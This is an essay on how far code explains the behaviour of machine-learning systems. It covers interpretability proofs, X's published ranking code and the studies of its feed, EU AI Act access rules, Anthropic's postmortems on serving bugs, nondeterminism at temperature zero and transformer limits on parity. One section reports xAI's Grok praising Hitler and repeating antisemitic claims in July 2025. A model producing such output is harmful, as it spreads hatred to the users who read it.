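A trace from a large model is also far too long to read. Running Llama 3 8B takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion per token. A 200-token reply takes about 3.2 trillion operations, and checking them at one per second would take around 100,000 years.

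The trace has the same fault as "scarlet", in an extreme form, because it includes every detail and doesn't show which of them could have been different without changing the answer. Woodward can justify ignoring the lowest level in ordinary physical systems because nobody ever has the complete physical description. That justification doesn't apply here, since anyone with the weights can produce the trace. If the trace is a poor explanation, it must be for some reason other than missing information.

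The most obvious reason code might fail to explain a model's learned behaviour is that the explanation is too long. In the slides for his talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross considers "I ran the model" as an explanation of what a model does. He rates it completely faithful but, for many applications, completely useless. He says it is too long, which is why nobody can feasibly produce it for all inputs and why it doesn't feel like an account of a mechanism.

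Lucius Bushnaq and Jason Gross disagree about which length matters. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. He wants to understand the combustion engine, not read a description of every plate and cable, and ultimately to be able to sketch a Python program that could talk. Gross answers, in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, that the explanation to shorten is the trace of the network running on all the text in its training data, not the blueprint. For Llama 3 8B, that trace would be about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, against 8 billion weights. Gross adds that a scholar who understood sparks and burning fuel could in principle follow the car's motion frame by frame, and would only have trouble fitting it all into his head. The building blocks of a network are even simpler,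 since they are just arithmetic.

An explanation can be much shorter than the trace, as with the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations and proves its exact accuracy. The average accuracy across the models was 99.92%.

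Gross and colleagues then examined the networks' internal workings and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention relative to the others by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses some of these facts needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst-case order. It takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average.

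The 4.6 percentage points are missing because the network is not fully understood, and a valid proof has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Proofs that simplified the network further took about 2<sup>21</sup> operations but guaranteed only 70% at best. Their guarantees were weak because the weights contain small, patternless terms whose worst cases multiply. In one example from Gross's slides, such terms produced a difference of at most about 1.85, but a crude calculation from the four matrices involved could rule out only differences above 2,732.

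These were tiny networks with one easy task, and the proofs concern overall accuracy rather than any particular answer. Still, they make the objection about length measurable. Gross said in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that he first wanted proofs about networks and later came to see them as a way to measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A bare trace is perfectly accurate but about as far from simple as possible.

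### The best case for the code

If brevity counts for so much, code has a strong claim. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and use the same ideas to build other systems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and although researchers can inspect every one, Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that people best understand neural networks through the rules by which they develop and learn. (Their real target was neuroscience, which they thought should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.)

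Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this is more than a gap in current knowledge, and they use two games to explain why. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Go has more than 10 to the power 10<sup>48</sup> possible games, and perhaps 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonable ones, if a game lasts 800 moves with 100 sensible choices at each. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position. Each rule in a Go book helps a little, but any small set of rules leaves out most of what a strong player knows. A network that plays Go well has to contain that knowledge in some form, so they doubt that a brief summary of the network could still play well.

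Everyday knowledge seems even harder to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. No general principle yields these facts, and people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not easily shrink them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were still unreadable.

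The number of possible games is the weakest part of this argument. Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps, also has astronomically many possible games when the heaps are large, but a short arithmetical rule wins from every position that can be won. Go is hard to summarise because nobody has found such a rule, and a large number of possible games doesn't mean that none exists.

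Go also shows that a short description need not bring understanding. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its training code, the rules of Go and a random seed therefore nearly determine all its weights, and they take up very little space. The network is highly compressible in that sense, but this short description doesn't explain why the program plays one move rather than another. This doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, who say only that compactness is necessary for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

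The sceptical argument also applies to the recipe. Two networks from the same 100 lines may disagree about a photograph because they learned from different photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can usefully communicate the training data as a whole. The recipe does explain why one way of building networks works better than another. Lillicrap and Kording consider this knowledge more useful, because someone building the next system can do more with a learning rule than with a finished set of weights. They are surely right for that purpose, but the recipe is less help to someone who wants to know why a finished system turned down a loan application.

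It is still an open question whether trained networks have short explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They do not argue that it is true, but say that the search for mechanisms would be intractable if it were false. They also suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. This is a loose standard, because if the length grew as the 0.9 power of the number of weights, an explanation of Llama 3 8B would still run to about 800 million symbols.

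Some recent evidence favours Lillicrap and Kording, who wrote that a good intermediate language for describing networks would let people construct powerful ones directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra wrote networks in this way, and they did well at Breakout but badly on handwritten digits. Lillicrap and Kording would have expected roughly this division between tasks with short rules and tasks without them.

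However, a network that is incompressible as a whole may still have parts with short explanations. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much without losing numbers, but one sentence about alphabetical order explains how people find a number in it. A language model's facts about balloons may be like the directory's entries, and the mechanism that retrieves them like its ordering. Bushnaq is asking for something close to an explanation of such a mechanism when he says he wants the engine and not the blueprint. Some who replied to him doubted that language models have such an engine, and one guessed that any short sketch would be disappointing. But people can explain a contrast without a working model of the whole network. They need to find what differed and how that changed the output, which can be simple even when the rest of the network is not.

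## What outsiders learn from published or inspected code

The case against code as an explanation has so far rested on analogies and small networks, but it can also be tested on Twitter (renamed X in 2023), a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company published the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed in March 2023, and published it again in 2026 after handing more of the ranking to a learned model. Researchers also measured what the feed showed people and how it affected their opinions, so we can compare what outsiders learned from the code with what they learned from the feed.

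### The 2023 ranking formula

The 2023 system gathered candidate posts, scored them and filtered the results. To score a post, a trained model predicted how likely a particular user was to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software then multiplied each probability $p_i$ by a weight $w_i$ that Twitter had chosen, and added up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

The table below applies Twitter's weights to two invented posts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* reproduce these weights. The table leaves out five other actions, such as opening the author's profile. Negative feedback means muting or blocking the author, or asking to see less.

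| Predicted action | Weight | Cat photo: probability | Adds to score | Political argument: probability | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.04% | −0.148 |
| Score | | | 0.144 | | 0.401 |

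The argument ranks first, although this user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on the argument had been 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the argument would have scored 0.105 and the photo would have ranked first. Someone who knows the formula but not the model's predictions can't tell which post will rank first.

In Twitter's published ranking code, a reply's weight is 27 times a like's and 13.5 times a retweet's. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) both give the figure as 27 retweets, which looks like a mistake. Even "27 likes" is misleading, because the weights multiply predicted probabilities; an actual reply doesn't add 13.5 points to a post. A larger error appears in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a collection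 of first reactions, where one early reader advises seeking likes because numbers in the code gave likes 30, retweets 20 and replies 1. Those numbers appear to belong to an earlier stage, which picks the posts to be ranked.

### What the 2023 code left out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed Twitter's code release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He concluded that nobody could use the code to find out why a particular tweet did or didn't reach a particular user. The models that ranked tweets were trained on records of past behaviour, and Twitter withheld both the models and the data, citing users' safety and privacy. Outsiders could train their own models with the published code, but Twitter could only suggest that they use simulated data. Twitter also withheld the code for training detectors of most kinds of rule-breaking, because it feared that people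 would use the code to evade detection. This was a significant gap because platforms increasingly push borderline posts down the feed without telling anyone.

Even the weights in the formula were not in the code. Twitter adjusted them often, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. The published list had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote. He considered the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and noted that a platform can release this kind of information without releasing any code.

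The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from Blue subscribers, who pay for the service, by between two and four. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gives those tweets two to four times the reach. In the example above, doubling the photo's score gives 0.288 and leaves it behind the argument, whereas multiplying it by four gives 0.576 and puts it first. A user who reads only the first post would therefore see the photo only with the larger boost. Users' reactions then affect what the algorithm does next, so the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the size of the gain, and only if it had compared users with and without the boost.

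### The 2026 releases

On 20 January 2026 X published the code of a new system that ranks posts with a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. According to the release's documentation, quoted in PPC Land (2026), X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The transformer takes in a user's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts 15 kinds of engagement. As in the 2023 formula, a weighted sum turns the predictions into a score, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the old system had counted actual likes and shares. The main change is that engineers used to define many of the model's input signals, while the new model learns its own from users' histories.

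X withheld the trained model, the training data and, this time, the values of the weights. It also left out the advertising code, which Musk had promised to include. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" and said nobody could really use it for auditing or oversight. He also said people posting advice on how to go viral couldn't possibly have drawn their conclusions from what X had released. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce X's algorithm because he had the code to run the model but not the model itself.

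The January code did establish one useful fact. When the transformer scores a batch of posts, the code prevents it from using information about one post to score another. Its predictions for a post therefore don't depend on which other posts are competing for a place, and this is true whatever the trained weights are. (Later steps do compare posts, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.)

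X has since filled some of the gaps. In May 2026, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that people can run from start to finish. On 13 August it published the weights, the filters and more of the ranking system, which made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60 predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link to a post 20 and a report −234. A long comment in the code explains why these weights don't mean that one report cancels out 468 likes. The software also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it.

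These additions address part of Thickstun's complaint, since outsiders can now calculate a score from a set of predictions. They would still need the exact model X was using and a person's history to reproduce that person's feed.

### What the feed showed people

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, a few months after the first release. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. The trial lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Some also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

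Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Anyone who had read the formula could have predicted the direction of that difference. But the formula has no terms for politics or news, and a reader could not have used it to predict the political differences that the researchers also found. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more often. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often, while posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often.

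The experiment also measured effects on people, which no one could have learned from code. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The probable reason, according to Gauthier and colleagues, is that users who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and people tend to keep following such accounts even when the algorithm is off. The researchers can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed also differ in other ways.

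However, the experiment doesn't show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. The cause could have been a rule written by an engineer or a learned prediction that these posts would attract more replies. The experiment compared only two feeds, so explaining what inside the algorithm produced the difference requires the code or the model.

A second study shows how the two kinds of evidence can help each other. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recorded the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's stated values. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things they didn't. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that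 replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. The large weight the formula gave replies helps explain their apparent influence. The study was observational, and the 2023 weights may have changed before the feeds were recorded. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger.

### When European authorities can demand source code

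X chose what to publish, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives authorities two ways to demand source code that companies would rather keep private.

Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, national authorities checking a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, start with the documentation and the datasets that the developer used for training, validation and testing. They can obtain source code only through a reasoned request. They must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they must have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

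Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when information from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, but Article 92 doesn't require it to do so or to exhaust other tests before asking for code.

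Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026. The power in Article 74 has little use until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. X's feed falls mainly under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission order very large platforms to explain their algorithms and databases and give access to them.

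The AI Act doesn't define source code, so an authority that asks for it may have to argue about whether the term covers trained weights. For the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems, an annex avoids this problem by naming trained models and their parameters. Treating code as a last resort protects trade secrets, and it also makes sense for investigations. An authority that wants to know whether a hiring system disadvantages older applicants will usually learn more by testing the system than by reading its code.

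### What inspection can verify

Defenders of code inspection can accept all this and still reply that code is the best evidence of the rules people have written, including rules a company has described badly or not at all. For example, Twitter's web page for Blue advertised priority for subscribers' replies, but Narayanan found that the page didn't mention the boost for their ordinary tweets.

Bier told readers on X that, to reduce ragebait, the company had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends. According to JOPR, the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts when two users follow each other. That makes the weight four times as large, not 15, and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. Bier also said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but nobody can check that without measuring the feed.

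Inspecting code can also expose hard-coded exceptions, but readers have to trace what the program does with them. In 2023 readers quickly found the labels "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", and some concluded that Twitter ranked these authors by special rules. According to CSMaP, the code measured how often users received tweets from certain groups, and Twitter later removed it. Counting Musk's tweets doesn't promote them, but a company that keeps such a count may well act on it. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, still said the earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. He considered the January 2026 version less transparent because a bias can now be in the learned model. The lack of exceptions in the code is therefore only weak evidence that a system treats everyone alike, although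 finding one is good evidence of special treatment.

An inspector also has to know that the published code is the code in use. The documentation for the January release described it as "representative of the model used internally" apart from some optimisations for scale, but outsiders had no way to confirm this. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it. Those reviewers would also need to check the trained model and the stored settings, because X can change what people see through either without editing the code.

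## Faults and variation that come from serving code and harness

Engineers inside a company can undo a change and see whether the old behaviour returns, which outside readers of its code cannot do. Some of the clearest successes of code-level explanations come from engineers who did this after users complained. The companies say the weights stayed the same throughout.

### Three faults in the serving code

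In August 2025 users began to report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, confirms that they were right and traces the trouble to three separate faults in the software that serves the model. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

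On 5 August the software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could handle a million tokens of text. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers, the problem grew, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next requests usually did too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

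On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips started to corrupt the output. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might include a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last fault was in how the software picks tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token. The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Ho (2025) explains in *Control MXU Floating Point Precision* that Google's designers accepted this loss for speed because research had shown that networks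 train about as well without the extra digits. But one part of the chip works in fp32, a 32-bit format, and the compiler can save time by running some steps in it. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, the compiler converts between the formats automatically.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can lose the best token:

1. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.4500, more than any other token.
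2. One step looks for the highest probability. It runs in fp32 and finds 0.4500.
3. Another step keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high, but it reads the probabilities in bf16. Between a quarter and a half, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512. The nearest one to 0.4500 is 230/512, or 0.4492.
4. Because 0.4492 is less than 0.4500, the software discards "cat".

All the other tokens fail the test too, which leaves an empty list, and the software's next output depends on how it handles one. Anthropic's real code was more complicated but had the same flaw. Steps that should have agreed on the top token ran at different precisions and disagreed.

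Anthropic added a workaround in 2024. On 26 August 2025 it rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with a method called approximate top-k, which can miss a few of them. The documentation of JAX, a library for programming these chips, gives a default target of finding 95% of the true top values. The misses should fall among the least likely candidates, where they do little harm. But a compiler bug sometimes made Anthropic's version return completely wrong results, though only for some model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server processes together). The bug came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after the top-k step, and even on whether engineers had switched on their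 debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Anthropic's routine tests caught none of these faults in time, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and this learned behaviour hid defects in the code around it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) concerns problems with the harness of its programming tool, Claude Code. People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

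| Change to Claude Code | In effect (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning erased on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could have switched back to high, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

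The erased reasoning was caused by a bug. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and the harness normally keeps this text in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic wanted to clear the old reasoning once so that resuming would take less computation. Instead, the harness cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up people's allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse stored work from earlier in the conversation.

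The source code contained everything needed to find this bug. Someone who noticed that the clearing happened at every turn could have predicted the symptoms without knowing much about the model, since nearly anyone who loses their notes will repeat themselves. But human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed it, and finding the cause took over a week after the complaints began. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, with the other code repositories it needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. How much a code-level account can explain therefore depends partly on the ability of the available readers, which is improving.

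Checking the prompt for mistakes would not have helped with the instruction to write less, because it contained none. The instruction told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a wider range of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single drop among many tests can be chance, though that is less likely when two models show the same one. Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7 is wordy and that this makes it smarter on hard problems, so a reader of the prompt might have suspected that the instruction would reduce quality somewhat. But only measuring what the models did could show whether it reduced quality on a given task, and by how much.

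### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A service with no faults can still give different answers to the same question. This is usually because tokens are chosen at random, but answers still vary at temperature zero, where there is no random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to the order in which chips add numbers.

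Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 23.4 and 23.4. The exact sum is 1276.8, but the machine's answer depends on where it starts:

$$(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 \;\to\; 1250 + 23.4 \;\to\; 1270$$

$$1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) \;\to\; 1230 + 46.8 \;\to\; 1280$$

The same thing happens in the formats that language models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. The result is about 1.0078 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first.

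Thinking Machines argues that the order of addition changes from one run to the next because the number of other people using the service changes. Yuan and colleagues give the more common explanation, that a graphics chip runs many threads at once and the order depends on how it schedules them. Against this, Thinking Machines points out that multiplying the same two matrices on such a chip 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, and that running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

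When a batch is large, each processor core can add up one request's whole sum. Doing the same with a small batch would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. In the example above, a single core gets 1270. If a second core adds the two small numbers and the first core then adds their total to 1230, the answer is 1280. A calculation is batch-invariant if batch size doesn't affect the result for any one request. Calculations in the standard software are not batch-invariant, so one person's request can change the last digits of a stranger's probabilities, although no information passes between the requests.

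Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant operations with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42.

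These differences can affect published scores. Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model, at temperature zero and in bf16, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With so few problems, each is worth more than 3 points, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was only 1 point. In fp32, the model's accuracy on the 30 problems didn't vary.

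Rounding can change an answer only where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, and the weights determine where that happens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices when each input ran alone with its choices when inputs ran in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all among the 1,405 where the model's two highest scores were closest together. Running each input alone a second time changed nothing, which supports Thinking Machines' explanation.

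Training can therefore also reduce the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to leave a wider gap between their top two tokens, without changing the serving code. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Batch size explains why Qwen gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens in one run and New York City in another, but not why its answers varied for his birthplace and not for his date of birth.

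### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline that evening.

Four days later xAI blamed a code change. The company said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which instructions had caused the behaviour and named three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to The New York Times' *Grok Chatbot Mirrored X Users' 'Extremist Views' in Antisemitic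 Posts, xAI Says* (2025), the old instructions also told it to be "maximally based", slang that the far right has adopted for defying mainstream views. xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted by Wccftech.

On the same day Musk gave a different explanation. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). On 9 July he had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" (PolitiFact, 2025).

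The two explanations are compatible because each explains a different contrast. xAI was explaining why Grok behaved worse on 8 July than it had a day earlier. The restored instructions explain that change well if the model was the same on both days, though outsiders have only xAI's word that it was. Musk was comparing Grok with a model that would have behaved acceptably under any reasonable prompt. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and many people could follow all three without praising Hitler. Something the model had learned led it to praise him when told to be "engaging" and "not afraid to offend".

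xAI's explanation also does not cover all of Grok's behaviour. On 6 July, the day before the code change, Grok wrote of "historical Jewish overrepresentation in studios" in Hollywood, according to iTiger's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*. Musk had announced a much improved Grok on 4 July. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on the website of the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, asks how the company had tested that update.

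xAI varied the instructions and kept the model fixed. Giving the same instructions and posts to several chatbots could show more exactly how much the instructions and the model each contributed. If the other chatbots were merely rude, the weights would explain the difference between them and Grok. Outsiders would find it harder to trace that difference to its origin, because xAI publishes its system prompts but, as The Decoder points out, little about Grok's training data.

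### What a reversal leaves open

Anthropic and xAI each attribute the fault to a dated software change because behaviour changed soon after it and engineers restored the old behaviour by reversing it. On the interventionist view this is strong evidence of a cause, and engineers can gather it without knowing what happens inside the model. The evidence is weaker when several changes overlap. Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the code there as a precaution. It was also repairing the other two faults in Sonnet 4 around the same time, so an improvement would not show that the top-k bug had ever affected that model.

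Reversing a change can also remove one cause of a behaviour and leave others in place. xAI deleted the old instructions and switched Grok's account back on. Within days, the company found that Grok 4, its new model, was calling itself "MechaHitler" again. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), users had asked the model for its surname, and because it had none, it searched the web and found the meme. xAI then changed the prompt again.

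Reversing a change also doesn't explain why the model reacts to it as it does. Anthropic knows which day it added the instruction to write less, but it doesn't say why a limit of 25 words between tool calls should make Claude worse at programming. Claude may use the text between tool calls to work things out, but nobody can confirm this from the prompt or the harness. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, his comment on the postmortem of the same name, that the models themselves were not to blame. That is true as an answer to why Claude Code was worse in April than in February. But a different model might not have got worse at programming under the same instruction, and Anthropic now plans to test every change to the prompt separately on each model.

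## What architecture and training recipe predict

A model's training recipe consists of its architecture, its objective, its data, the optimiser that adjusts its weights, and settings such as the number of weights. Engineers choose the recipe before there is a model to test or inspect. Forecasting behaviour from the recipe is a harder test of a code-level account than undoing a faulty update, which explains something that has already happened, because nobody has yet seen the behaviour being forecast.

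### A task that transformers learn badly

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. A person can find it by reading along the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Transformers are surprisingly bad at this, and *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) explained part of the reason from the architecture alone.

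Hahn first considered "hard" attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score. He proved that fixing a small share of the symbols can draw every head towards them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long the string is. Flipping an ignored symbol changes the right answer but not the network's answer, so the network must be wrong on one of the two strings.

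Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Once training has fixed the weights, attention scores can differ only so much, so in a string of $n$ symbols no position gets more than some constant divided by $n$ of the attention. Changing one symbol therefore moves the average by an amount that shrinks as the string grows. Later steps can magnify the change, but each only by a limited factor, and the number of layers is fixed. If $K$ stands for all these factors together,

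$$|\text{change in output}| \le \frac{K}{n}$$

Suppose $K$ is 50. Changing one symbol can then move the output by up to 5 in a string of 10 symbols, but by at most 0.05 in a string of 1,000. To compute parity confidently, a network's output has to change sharply between "even" and "odd" whenever one symbol changes. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe the result as a loss of confidence, with the network's answers becoming little better than chance as strings get longer.

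Chiang and Cholak found a gap in Hahn's soft-attention argument. Transformers include a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. If those numbers are almost equal, the step can magnify tiny differences without a fixed limit. Chiang and Cholak designed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalisation to make it as confident as they liked. By Hahn's argument, transformers should also struggle to report whether a string starts with a 1, since changing one symbol can change that answer too, but they learn this easily.

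Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, therefore studied which functions a transformer can learn through training, rather than which it could compute with ideal weights. They measured a task's sensitivity, which is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Sensitivity is $n$ for parity and 1 for the first-symbol task. For deciding whether most symbols are 1s, which transformers also learn well, it grows only like the square root of $n$.

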